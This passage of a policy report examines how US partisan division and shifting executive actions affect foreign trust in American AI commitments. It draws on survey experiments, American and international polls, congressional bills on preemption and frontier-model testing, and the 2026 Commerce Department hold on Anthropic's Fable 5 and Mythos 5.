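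Experiments need to measure foreigners' reactions to divided government and to polarization separately, because either can occur without the other. Of the 30 Congresses between 1969 and 2025, 20 sat under divided government, including some from years when the parties were much closer together. Since January 2025, the United States has had a unified government and a polarized public. Comparing foreign opinion in years of unified and divided government would not show the effect of polarization in recent decades, because polarization was present throughout. A single election can also end divided government, but polarization may continue whoever wins.

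Polarization may also change the effect of divided government, because it leaves a president with fewer opponents willing to bargain. The draft estimates the average effect of each condition but does not test whether divided government does more harm when the public is polarized.

### Evidence from Japan and from allied officials

An experiment in Japan illustrates how doubts about a country's ability to act can differ from doubts about its intentions. In *Does Russian election interference damage support for US alliances?*, Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2023) studied how Japanese citizens reacted to news about Russia's interference in the 2016 election. According to Dartmouth's *When American Democracy Looks Weak, Alliances May Erode*, they surveyed about 2,600 people in December 2019. One group read that the interference had damaged American democracy, another read that it had not, and a third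 read nothing. The researchers then asked participants whether the United States would keep its promise to defend Japan, and whether it was able to.

The effect was clearest on the second question, where people who read that the interference had succeeded had less faith in America's capacity to defend Japan. This resembles the distinction between capacity and willingness, but the study did not test domestic division. A country that fails to stop foreign interference in its elections may look weak even if its parties agree.

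None of these experiments surveyed the officials who negotiate agreements, but public opinion still matters to those officials because voters can punish governments for unpopular deals. Webley-Brown and Sukin point to New Zealand, where public opposition to nuclear weapons contributed to the country's break with the ANZUS alliance in the 1980s. A separate study, described in Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision making*, found that public opinion can shift elite views on using nuclear weapons first but has less influence on retaliation. Myrick cites Joshua Kertzer's finding that much of the gap between elite and public opinion comes from differences in age, education and other characteristics rather than from expertise.

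The respondents closest to officials in these experiments were 581 people in Webley-Brown and Sukin's survey who worked in law, national security, government or international organizations. In this group, polarization reduced favorability by 8.6 points, about half as much as in the full sample, and belief in the promise of protection by 1.3 points, but neither effect was statistically significant. People with professional experience may care less about polarization, perhaps because they know more about how alliances work. But the group is too small to rule out an effect as large as the public's, and it includes lawyers with no role in foreign policy.

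Dodge (2025) interviewed current and former allied officials and outside experts for *U.S. Domestic Polarization and Implications for Allied Assurance*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. They told her that polarization makes American policy unpredictable. Many allies treated the American debate over aid to Ukraine as a test of whether the United States would help them too. After the Trump administration suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine in 2025, some European experts questioned their countries' purchases of F-35 fighter jets and other weapons that depend on continuing American support. A government that relies on American AI models or chips might have similar worries.

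The interviews cannot show how much of this doubt comes from polarization. The suspension was a president's decision, and allies could have objected to it just as much if Americans had been united behind it. Dodge argues that Trump's approach reflects a broader movement in American society, but she notes that allies focus on Trump personally. In her account, many foreign officials know little about how Washington makes policy and rely on headlines that exaggerate its divisions. If so, their doubts could grow even when Congress is cooperating.

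Allied opinion was divided. Dodge found that most European experts criticized the administration's treatment of NATO and Ukraine, while others welcomed its pressure on Europe to spend more on defense. Survey respondents were divided too. British Conservatives thought better of the United States than other respondents did in 2018, and in the five-country survey people were 11.7 points more favorable when the imagined president's party matched their own ideology, a larger effect than that of divided government. Foreign governments may therefore judge an American promise partly by whether they like the party that made it.

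Doubt does not always lead allies to leave, either. Dodge observes that European members of NATO have few realistic alternatives to American protection. In TNSR's *US Military Primacy and Alliance Resilience* (2026), Bence Nemeth recalls asking a senior British air force officer in April 2025 what Trump's return might mean for alliances. The officer replied that politics in Washington changes every few years, and that shared data links, bases and intelligence networks matter more. This is only one officer's view, but it suggests that AI could be different, because few international AI arrangements have had time to build anything comparable.

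### What a test of AI promises would need

The results on nuclear protection are hard to apply to an AI agreement. An ally under attack needs the United States to act within hours or days, and the president can order a nuclear response without Congress. An agreement to test frontier models would require steady work over many years, and probably a law requiring companies to cooperate. Divided government and the risk of reversal might therefore matter more for AI than for defense. On the other hand, allies want American protection and mostly cannot replace it, while an AI agreement might impose burdens they would rather avoid.

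An experiment on AI would first need a specific promise. Respondents might read that the United States has offered to share the results of safety tests on frontier models for ten years if their own government funds a compatible testing institute. Researchers could then randomly vary whether the president's party controls Congress, whether the parties agree about AI, and how much their supporters dislike each other. The text would have to describe agreement on AI separately from general polarization, because people who read only that Americans are polarized might wrongly assume that the parties are far apart on AI too. Myrick noted in 2026 that investment in technological competitiveness still had substantial support from both parties.

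The experiment should also vary the legal form of the promise. Webley-Brown and Sukin varied what they told respondents about whether a president needs Congress's approval to defend an ally. An experiment on AI could describe the offer as a treaty awaiting a Senate vote, an executive agreement or a political commitment. If polarization reduced confidence mainly in the treaty, respondents would probably be worried that the Senate would block it. If it reduced confidence mainly in the other two, they would more likely be worried that the United States would later back out.

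The experiment should also vary whether the president wants the agreement, to separate doubts about capacity from doubts about willingness. A respondent who doubts a reluctant president is judging willingness, but if confidence also falls when an enthusiastic president faces a hostile Congress, the respondent doubts the country's capacity. Neither existing experiment described what the president wanted.

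The most useful questions would ask whether the respondent's country should join, how much it should spend, and whether it should demand something extra in return, rather than how the respondent feels. Some respondents could read the same offer from the European Union or Japan. Without that comparison, a researcher could mistake a general reluctance to join AI agreements for doubt about the United States. Respondents will also differ in how much they already trust the United States to regulate AI, so the survey should measure that trust before they read the offer.

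Such a study would need large samples outside the usual allies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, a researcher needs roughly 3,100 people in each country. Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia would be useful to study alongside India because none of them relies on an American nuclear guarantee and all could choose between American and Chinese AI.

Researchers could ask 200 officials from many countries to each judge ten hypothetical agreements with randomly chosen features, since nobody could recruit 3,100 AI negotiators from one country. That would produce 2,000 judgments, although ten answers from one official carry less information than one answer from each of ten officials. The survey would have to be anonymous, because officials might answer less candidly if they thought their own government or Washington could identify them.

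## Polls on AI regulation in the United States and abroad

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI about equally, and majorities of both want the government to regulate it more. They differ more on whom they trust to regulate it and on whether the United States should work with other countries.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. The gap closed partly because the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46 percent in 2023, Mahoning Matters reported.

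Two later polls repeated earlier questions, which helps show whether the parties are moving apart. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 and compares some answers with 2024. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. Most respondents took part in both. The figures are percentages.

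| Opinion | Republicans, earlier | Democrats, earlier | Republicans, later | Democrats, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 70 | 54 | 61 | 74 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | 60 | 59 | 53 | 65 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 53 | 77 | 58 | 80 |
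| AI will have a negative impact on the country (Annenberg) | 38 | 45 | 36 | 41 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg) | 39 | 57 | 54 | 69 |

The gap on regulation shrank from 24 points to 22, a change well within sampling error, and four months is too short to establish a trend. But the gap in trust in companies widened from 1 point to 12.

The partisan gap in confidence in the government was about the same size in 2024 and 2026, but it reversed direction. Republicans were more doubtful in 2024, when Biden was president, and Democrats were more doubtful in 2026 under Trump. Many people seem to answer this question according to who is in the White House. If that continues, much of the party opposing the president, whichever party that is, will doubt any American AI regulator.

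Questions that name politicians divide the parties much more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a poll on whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

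Partisan gaps are much smaller when poll questions are about particular rules and don't mention a politician. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats supported a formal review of advanced models before their release, the Star-Telegram reported.

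### Wording and weakly held views

Polls taken within weeks of each other can give very different results. In early June 2026, 45 percent of 2,585 registered voters said there was "too little" government regulation of AI, according to Columbia Gorge News (2026). Annenberg's figure for June and July was 68 percent of adults. About 19 percent of the voters in the first poll chose none of the three main answers, compared with 2 percent or less in Annenberg's. Excluding these people from both polls reduces the difference from 23 points to about 14. The rest may come from the wording, since Annenberg asked what the government had done, or from Annenberg's inclusion of adults who aren't registered to vote.

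People can also give the same answer for opposite reasons. Someone with no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively may expect it to do too little, do too much, or do the job badly. A Democrat who said in 2026 that the government had done too little may have been judging Trump more than AI policy.

Respondents to the Maryland survey read a briefing and arguments on both sides before they answered, so their answers were closer to considered opinion. Most found the case against regulation convincing, but they found the case for it more convincing. Few voters will study AI policy this way, however. The survey also drew on online panels that people choose to join, so its respondents may be unusually interested in public affairs.

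People's views were moderately stable between Annenberg's first and second surveys. The correlation between a person's answers in the two surveys was 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on local data centers, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Opposition to data centers also rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Views on an international AI agreement, which most people have probably never thought about, may be even less stable.

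### Treaties and coordination with other countries

The parties split when pollsters ask about international cooperation in general terms. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Overall, 51 percent chose coordination and 49 percent chose independence. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. In the same poll, large majorities of both parties, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans, said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

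Republicans look much less opposed to cooperation when the partners are friendly countries. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI technology, only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the country to work independently. Thirty percent preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, and others preferred a smaller group of the closest allies. Among Democrats, 58 percent chose the broad coalition. Gallup's result does not contradict Fox's, because developing AI with allies is different from accepting common rules. But it suggests that a president could win more Republican support for an agreement among allies than for one open to every country.

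Republicans and Democrats can support a treaty on a specific danger at nearly the same rate. In the Maryland survey, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban. Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. Majorities also found the arguments against the ban convincing, including that it could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it.

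The Maryland researchers surveyed competitive states and congressional districts for the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). In nearly all of them, about two-thirds or more of each party supported every AI proposal, including the weapons ban. The researchers had picked questions that had previously won support from both parties, so the results show that the agreement extends to competitive districts but make the parties appear to agree more than they do overall.

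Many Americans might welcome slower AI development. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. But a negotiated slowdown would probably have to include China, and only 13 percent of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively in 2025. In June 2026, 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while larger shares of both parties thought China was ahead (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who think China is ahead might oppose a slowdown because it would stop the United States from catching up, or favor one because it would hold China back.

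### Preferences in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 to test what kinds of AI regulation people prefer. They used online panels, with at least 2,000 respondents in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal had three randomly assigned features: whether it aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether it put governments or technology companies in charge, and whether it relied on rules set by each country or agreed by many. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

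| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Governments instead of companies | International instead of national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |

Five of these effects could be due to chance: safety in China and India, government control in India and South Africa, and international rules in the United States. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive position. This fits the view that the United States holds back because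 of its interests. But the study includes only two such countries, so other differences between them and the rest could also explain the result.

The American figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so a strong average preference in either direction is unlikely. But two large groups with opposite preferences could also produce an average near zero, as one would expect from the Fox poll. Lundgren and Tallberg did not report results by American party. They found that left-right ideology made little difference across the seven countries, but they measured ideology with questions about economic issues such as income equality. People who supported international cooperation even if it meant giving up some sovereignty preferred international AI rules, while those who opposed such cooperation showed almost no preference.

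The results also varied by subject. Across all seven countries, international rules gained 5.0 points for AI in warfare, but only 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This may help explain why the autonomous weapons treaty did so well in Maryland's survey.

Lundgren and Tallberg describe current American policy as favoring innovation, company self-regulation and national rules. Their American estimates imply that respondents would choose such a proposal about 40 percent of the time, and one with the three opposite features about 60 percent of the time. Nearly all of that difference comes from respondents' preference for safety over innovation. American opinion therefore seems to give a president a reason to make AI safer, but little reason to seek or avoid international rules.

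Only 57 percent of the American respondents passed a demanding attention check, but the overall results were slightly stronger among those who did. The proposals were also abstract, which is a more serious problem for predicting support for a treaty. Respondents read nothing about whether China would join, who would enforce the rules or which country would lead.

### Foreign trust in the United States, the EU and China

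People abroad may want international rules without wanting the United States to write them. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports on a survey of adults in 25 countries in early 2025. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Forty-eight percent distrusted the United States and 60 percent distrusted China. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 people by phone between January 8 and April 26, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

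People trusted the EU most, even though its 27 member governments often disagree, and China least, despite its having no competing parties that take turns in power. Trust in a regulator therefore does not simply follow from unity at home. But the EU, China and the United States differ in many other ways, including in the laws they have passed, so this comparison cannot show that division does no harm.

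Trust also varied widely between countries. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, as did half or more in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. Most European publics distrusted it. India and South Africa were also among the countries where Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for international rules, so an American proposal might start with some goodwill there. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, however, more people trusted China than distrusted it, and their governments could look to either country.

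Respondents' general opinions of the United States seem to shape many of their answers. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favorable view of the country trusted it on AI regulation, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavorable view. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted it, compared with 15 percent of those on the left. Ideology also mattered in the survey experiments on American polarization. A Democratic president might therefore gain trust on the foreign left and lose some on the right, even if American AI policy did not change.

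Pew asked about effective regulation, not about whether Washington would keep an international promise. Americans themselves were divided, with 44 percent trusting their own country, including 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats. According to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a lower figure of 31 percent for Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest of any country in that survey. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* instead puts Greece last, at 22 percent. Because the two surveys put different countries last, small differences between countries in such rankings mean little.

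### Why popular rules may not pass

Most voters want more AI regulation, but few appear to choose candidates because of it. *Views of AI and Data Centers*, a December 2025 poll by the left-leaning Navigator Research, found that 60 percent of Americans wanted more regulation but few ranked AI as a top issue. Only 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 percent trusted Republicans more, so neither party had a clear advantage.

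Voters sound more committed when pollsters ask about AI alone. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 percent of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for AI regulation and jobs. But people can call many issues important, and a politician who ignores AI risks losing only those who care about it more than about prices, healthcare or their usual party.

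Republican leaders have so far taken that risk. Trump's AI policy centers on deregulation, but Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters do not think having no regulation is best (*Poll*, 2026). These voters might still vote Republican for other reasons.

Voters who want more regulation also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should lead. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were unsure. Many Democrats want more regulation but do not trust the current administration to regulate well, so they might oppose a federal law that replaced stricter state rules. Supporters of regulation could therefore defeat a bill that most of them would prefer to no new law.

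Companies have a much clearer incentive than the public to influence AI legislation. A safety-testing rule might cost an AI developer millions of dollars and delay its products, so the developer has good reason to pay lobbyists to follow every amendment. The rule's benefits are spread over the whole population, and most people will never learn how their senator voted. The people who deal with legislators may also have different priorities from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points weaker among respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs.

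Even strong public support in both parties does not guarantee a treaty the Senate votes it needs. In February 2026, 81 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats favored nuclear arms control treaties with Russia, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Yet most Republican senators voted against New START, one such treaty, in 2010.

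## What Congress and the White House have done about AI since 2023

Congress can pass an AI law when the subject is narrow. The Take It Down Act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It passed the House 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it the next month. Congress has not passed a law on how companies build, test and release frontier models, although most voters in both parties want more regulation.

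In 2023 and 2024, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate, Republican senator John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee but no further. In September 2026, when Thune was majority leader of a Republican Senate, he and Klobuchar were still working on a successor bill, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

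### The moratorium and later attempts at preemption

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. Democrats, with 47 seats, could not remove the moratorium alone.

Republican opposition defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Her compromise with Ted Cruz would have shortened the moratorium to five years. After she abandoned the compromise, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

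That count makes the Senate look more united than it was, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the final version left it out.

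Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

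Preemption gained a Democratic sponsor in June 2026, when Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined Republican Jay Obernolte of California on a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026), making them harder for a later president to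 abolish.

In July the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although some Democrats still disliked the preemption clause.

In a little over a year, the proposals went from preempting state AI laws for ten years with no federal rules to preempting them for three years in exchange for duties on developers. The remaining disagreement is over how much federal protection would justify setting state laws aside. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a deal on a strong one.

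### What state laws supply

California's SB 53 covers some of what a federal law might. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

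These laws have effects beyond their states because developers sell the same models everywhere. Regulators in Brussels or Nairobi can also read a safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy California. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish the same kind of framework, so California's approach could survive in federal law even if Congress suspended SB 53.

A state law is still a poor basis for American leadership abroad. California's SB 53 does not require the government to test models before release, and it gives the state no power to block one. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, so California cannot offer its rules in exchange for another country's commitments. The federal government could negotiate using SB 53's rules, but its current policy is to remove state laws like it.

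### The stall of September 2026

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The heads of several leading laboratories also called for slower development. Lawmakers from both parties responded by promoting bills they had already written, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

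Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for the risk that people could lose control of it, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

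None of these bills came to a vote before the House left for a six-week recess. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls what reaches the floor, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its edge over China. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

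Some Republicans disagreed with Johnson. Tillis rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had convinced him that AI development must slow down.

Basu (2026) found in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Democrats agreed AI was an urgent issue but not on what to do about it. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with subpoena power. Basu thought a federal agreement was unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won Congress, because any serious law would need Trump's signature.

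The stall in Congress is weaker evidence that political division blocked action than it first appears. Trump did not want a law, so Congress did not stop him from doing anything. Party leaders never held a vote, so the stall does not show that the parties could not agree. The evidence is stronger under Biden, who asked Congress to legislate on AI and did not get a general law. But AI was a less prominent issue then, and no bill had come close enough to passing to show who would have opposed it.

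### Chips in the defense bill

Some members of Congress have wanted stricter chip controls than the president has. The Senate's version of the 2025 defense bill would have made American chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to domestic buyers before selling them to China. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren had promoted the idea together. The White House opposed it, Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December, so Trump got the outcome he wanted without a veto. That same month, he announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200.

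| Measure | Outcome | Main split |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Among Republicans |
| Preemption in the defense bill, 2025 | Left out | Between the parties, and among Republicans |
| Priority for US chip buyers, 2025 | Passed the Senate, left out of the final bill | Senators of both parties against the White House |
| Obernolte-Trahan bill, 2026 | No floor vote by mid-September | Among Democrats over preemption, and among Republicans over the need for a law |
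| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | No floor vote by mid-September | Sponsors from both parties against Republican leaders and the president |

Only one of the five splits ran mainly between the parties, and some Republicans sided with the Democrats on that one. Differences in what the two parties want therefore explain less of the record on AI than they would of the record on climate change or immigration.

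### From Biden's orders to Trump's

Congress has passed no general AI law, so presidents have made most federal AI policy by executive order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a new AI plan, and in July he signed orders promoting AI exports, speeding up permits for data centers and barring "woke AI" from government use.

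Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI remained in force much longer, until Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026. The guidance issued with Biden's memorandum had prohibited some military uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded that guidance and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement. It keeps commanders responsible for how their forces use AI but puts more emphasis on adopting it quickly. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, which includes ensuring that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on.

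In both cases, a new president reversed a predecessor's decision, once after a few hours and once after more than 16 months. The difference suggests that a new president does not review everything at once, and that a less politically prominent document may last longer. Even so, a foreign partner could not have relied on either document.

By mid-2026 Trump had also moved away from his own position. In May he delayed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system for advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a slimmer version, Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".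 The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

The review period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, too few models qualified, or 30 days was too short to find the dangers.

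The same analysis found that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked, and that federal policy under both relied largely on voluntary testing and partnerships with companies. But Biden's order gave more weight to safety in a broad sense, including whether AI systems act in line with human values, while Trump's concentrates on cyberattacks and the theft of American technology.

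The federal AI testing center is the clearest example of an institution both presidents kept. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the center signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under Biden, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, under Trump. Its survival shows that work that suits both parties can face little risk of reversal, even without a law to protect it. But Executive Order 14409 gives the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies, and only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses the center. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new framework would use the center's tests or run alongside them.

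### The hold on Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, the Trump administration signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing under its own framework. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny two new models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected users. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

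The government believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It had tested the safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute before the launch. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quoted a White House official who gave a different account and called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Outsiders could not easily judge between the two accounts because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, the government did not publish its order.

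The administration changed course twice more that month. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a group of large American companies and agencies. On June 30 it lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request, so the new caution extended beyond Anthropic.

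The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed what could happen to countries that rely too heavily on certain models. At the G7 summit in France, Emmanuel Macron discussed with other leaders and company executives how to give allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

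In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compared the reaction to the one he saw as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry expected the hold to encourage the 46 or so countries already paying for AI systems of their own.

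The hold probably strengthened those plans but did not start them. The EU had announced its program to reduce dependence on foreign technology in early June, before the Commerce Department acted. Governments also had few alternatives. In *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models could be an attractive backup for some uses, but no country was close enough to the United States in data centers and chips to worry the administration.

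Some governments that had doubts about Washington still cooperated with it. On June 25 and 26, before the administration lifted the controls, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands were among ten new partners that joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. They may have wanted more influence over American decisions, or they may have cared more about secure supplies of chips and minerals than about losing one company's models for two weeks.

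The hold raised doubts abroad even though the president had not changed and Congress was not hostile, so party polarization does not explain those doubts. Division may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. OpenAI also objected to case-by-case decisions, and both companies wanted the administration to adopt a fixed procedure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A law with published criteria would have given foreign governments some basis for predicting what Washington would do.

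The main changes in White House policy from 2023 to mid-2026 fall into two groups.

| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Between presidents |
| May 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's chip diffusion rule | Between presidents |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump creates a voluntary review after delaying a broader version | Within one presidency |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump replaces Biden's security memorandum | Between presidents |
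| June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department stops foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Within one presidency |
| June 26–30, 2026 | Commerce Department eases the controls, then lifts them | Within one presidency |

Partners can prepare for a new president to reverse policy because they know when elections are, but they had no comparable warning of the changes in June. The survival formula counts only elections, so it makes promises that depend on executive discretion look safer than they are.

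### Factions and the president's changing tone

Some officials want to sell American AI to the world, while others want to keep its most dangerous abilities away from foreigners. The July 2025 order on exports served the first goal, and the Fable hold served the second. Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI plan, said the hold showed that the strategy behind the export program was "no longer relevant" to decision makers, according to *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026).

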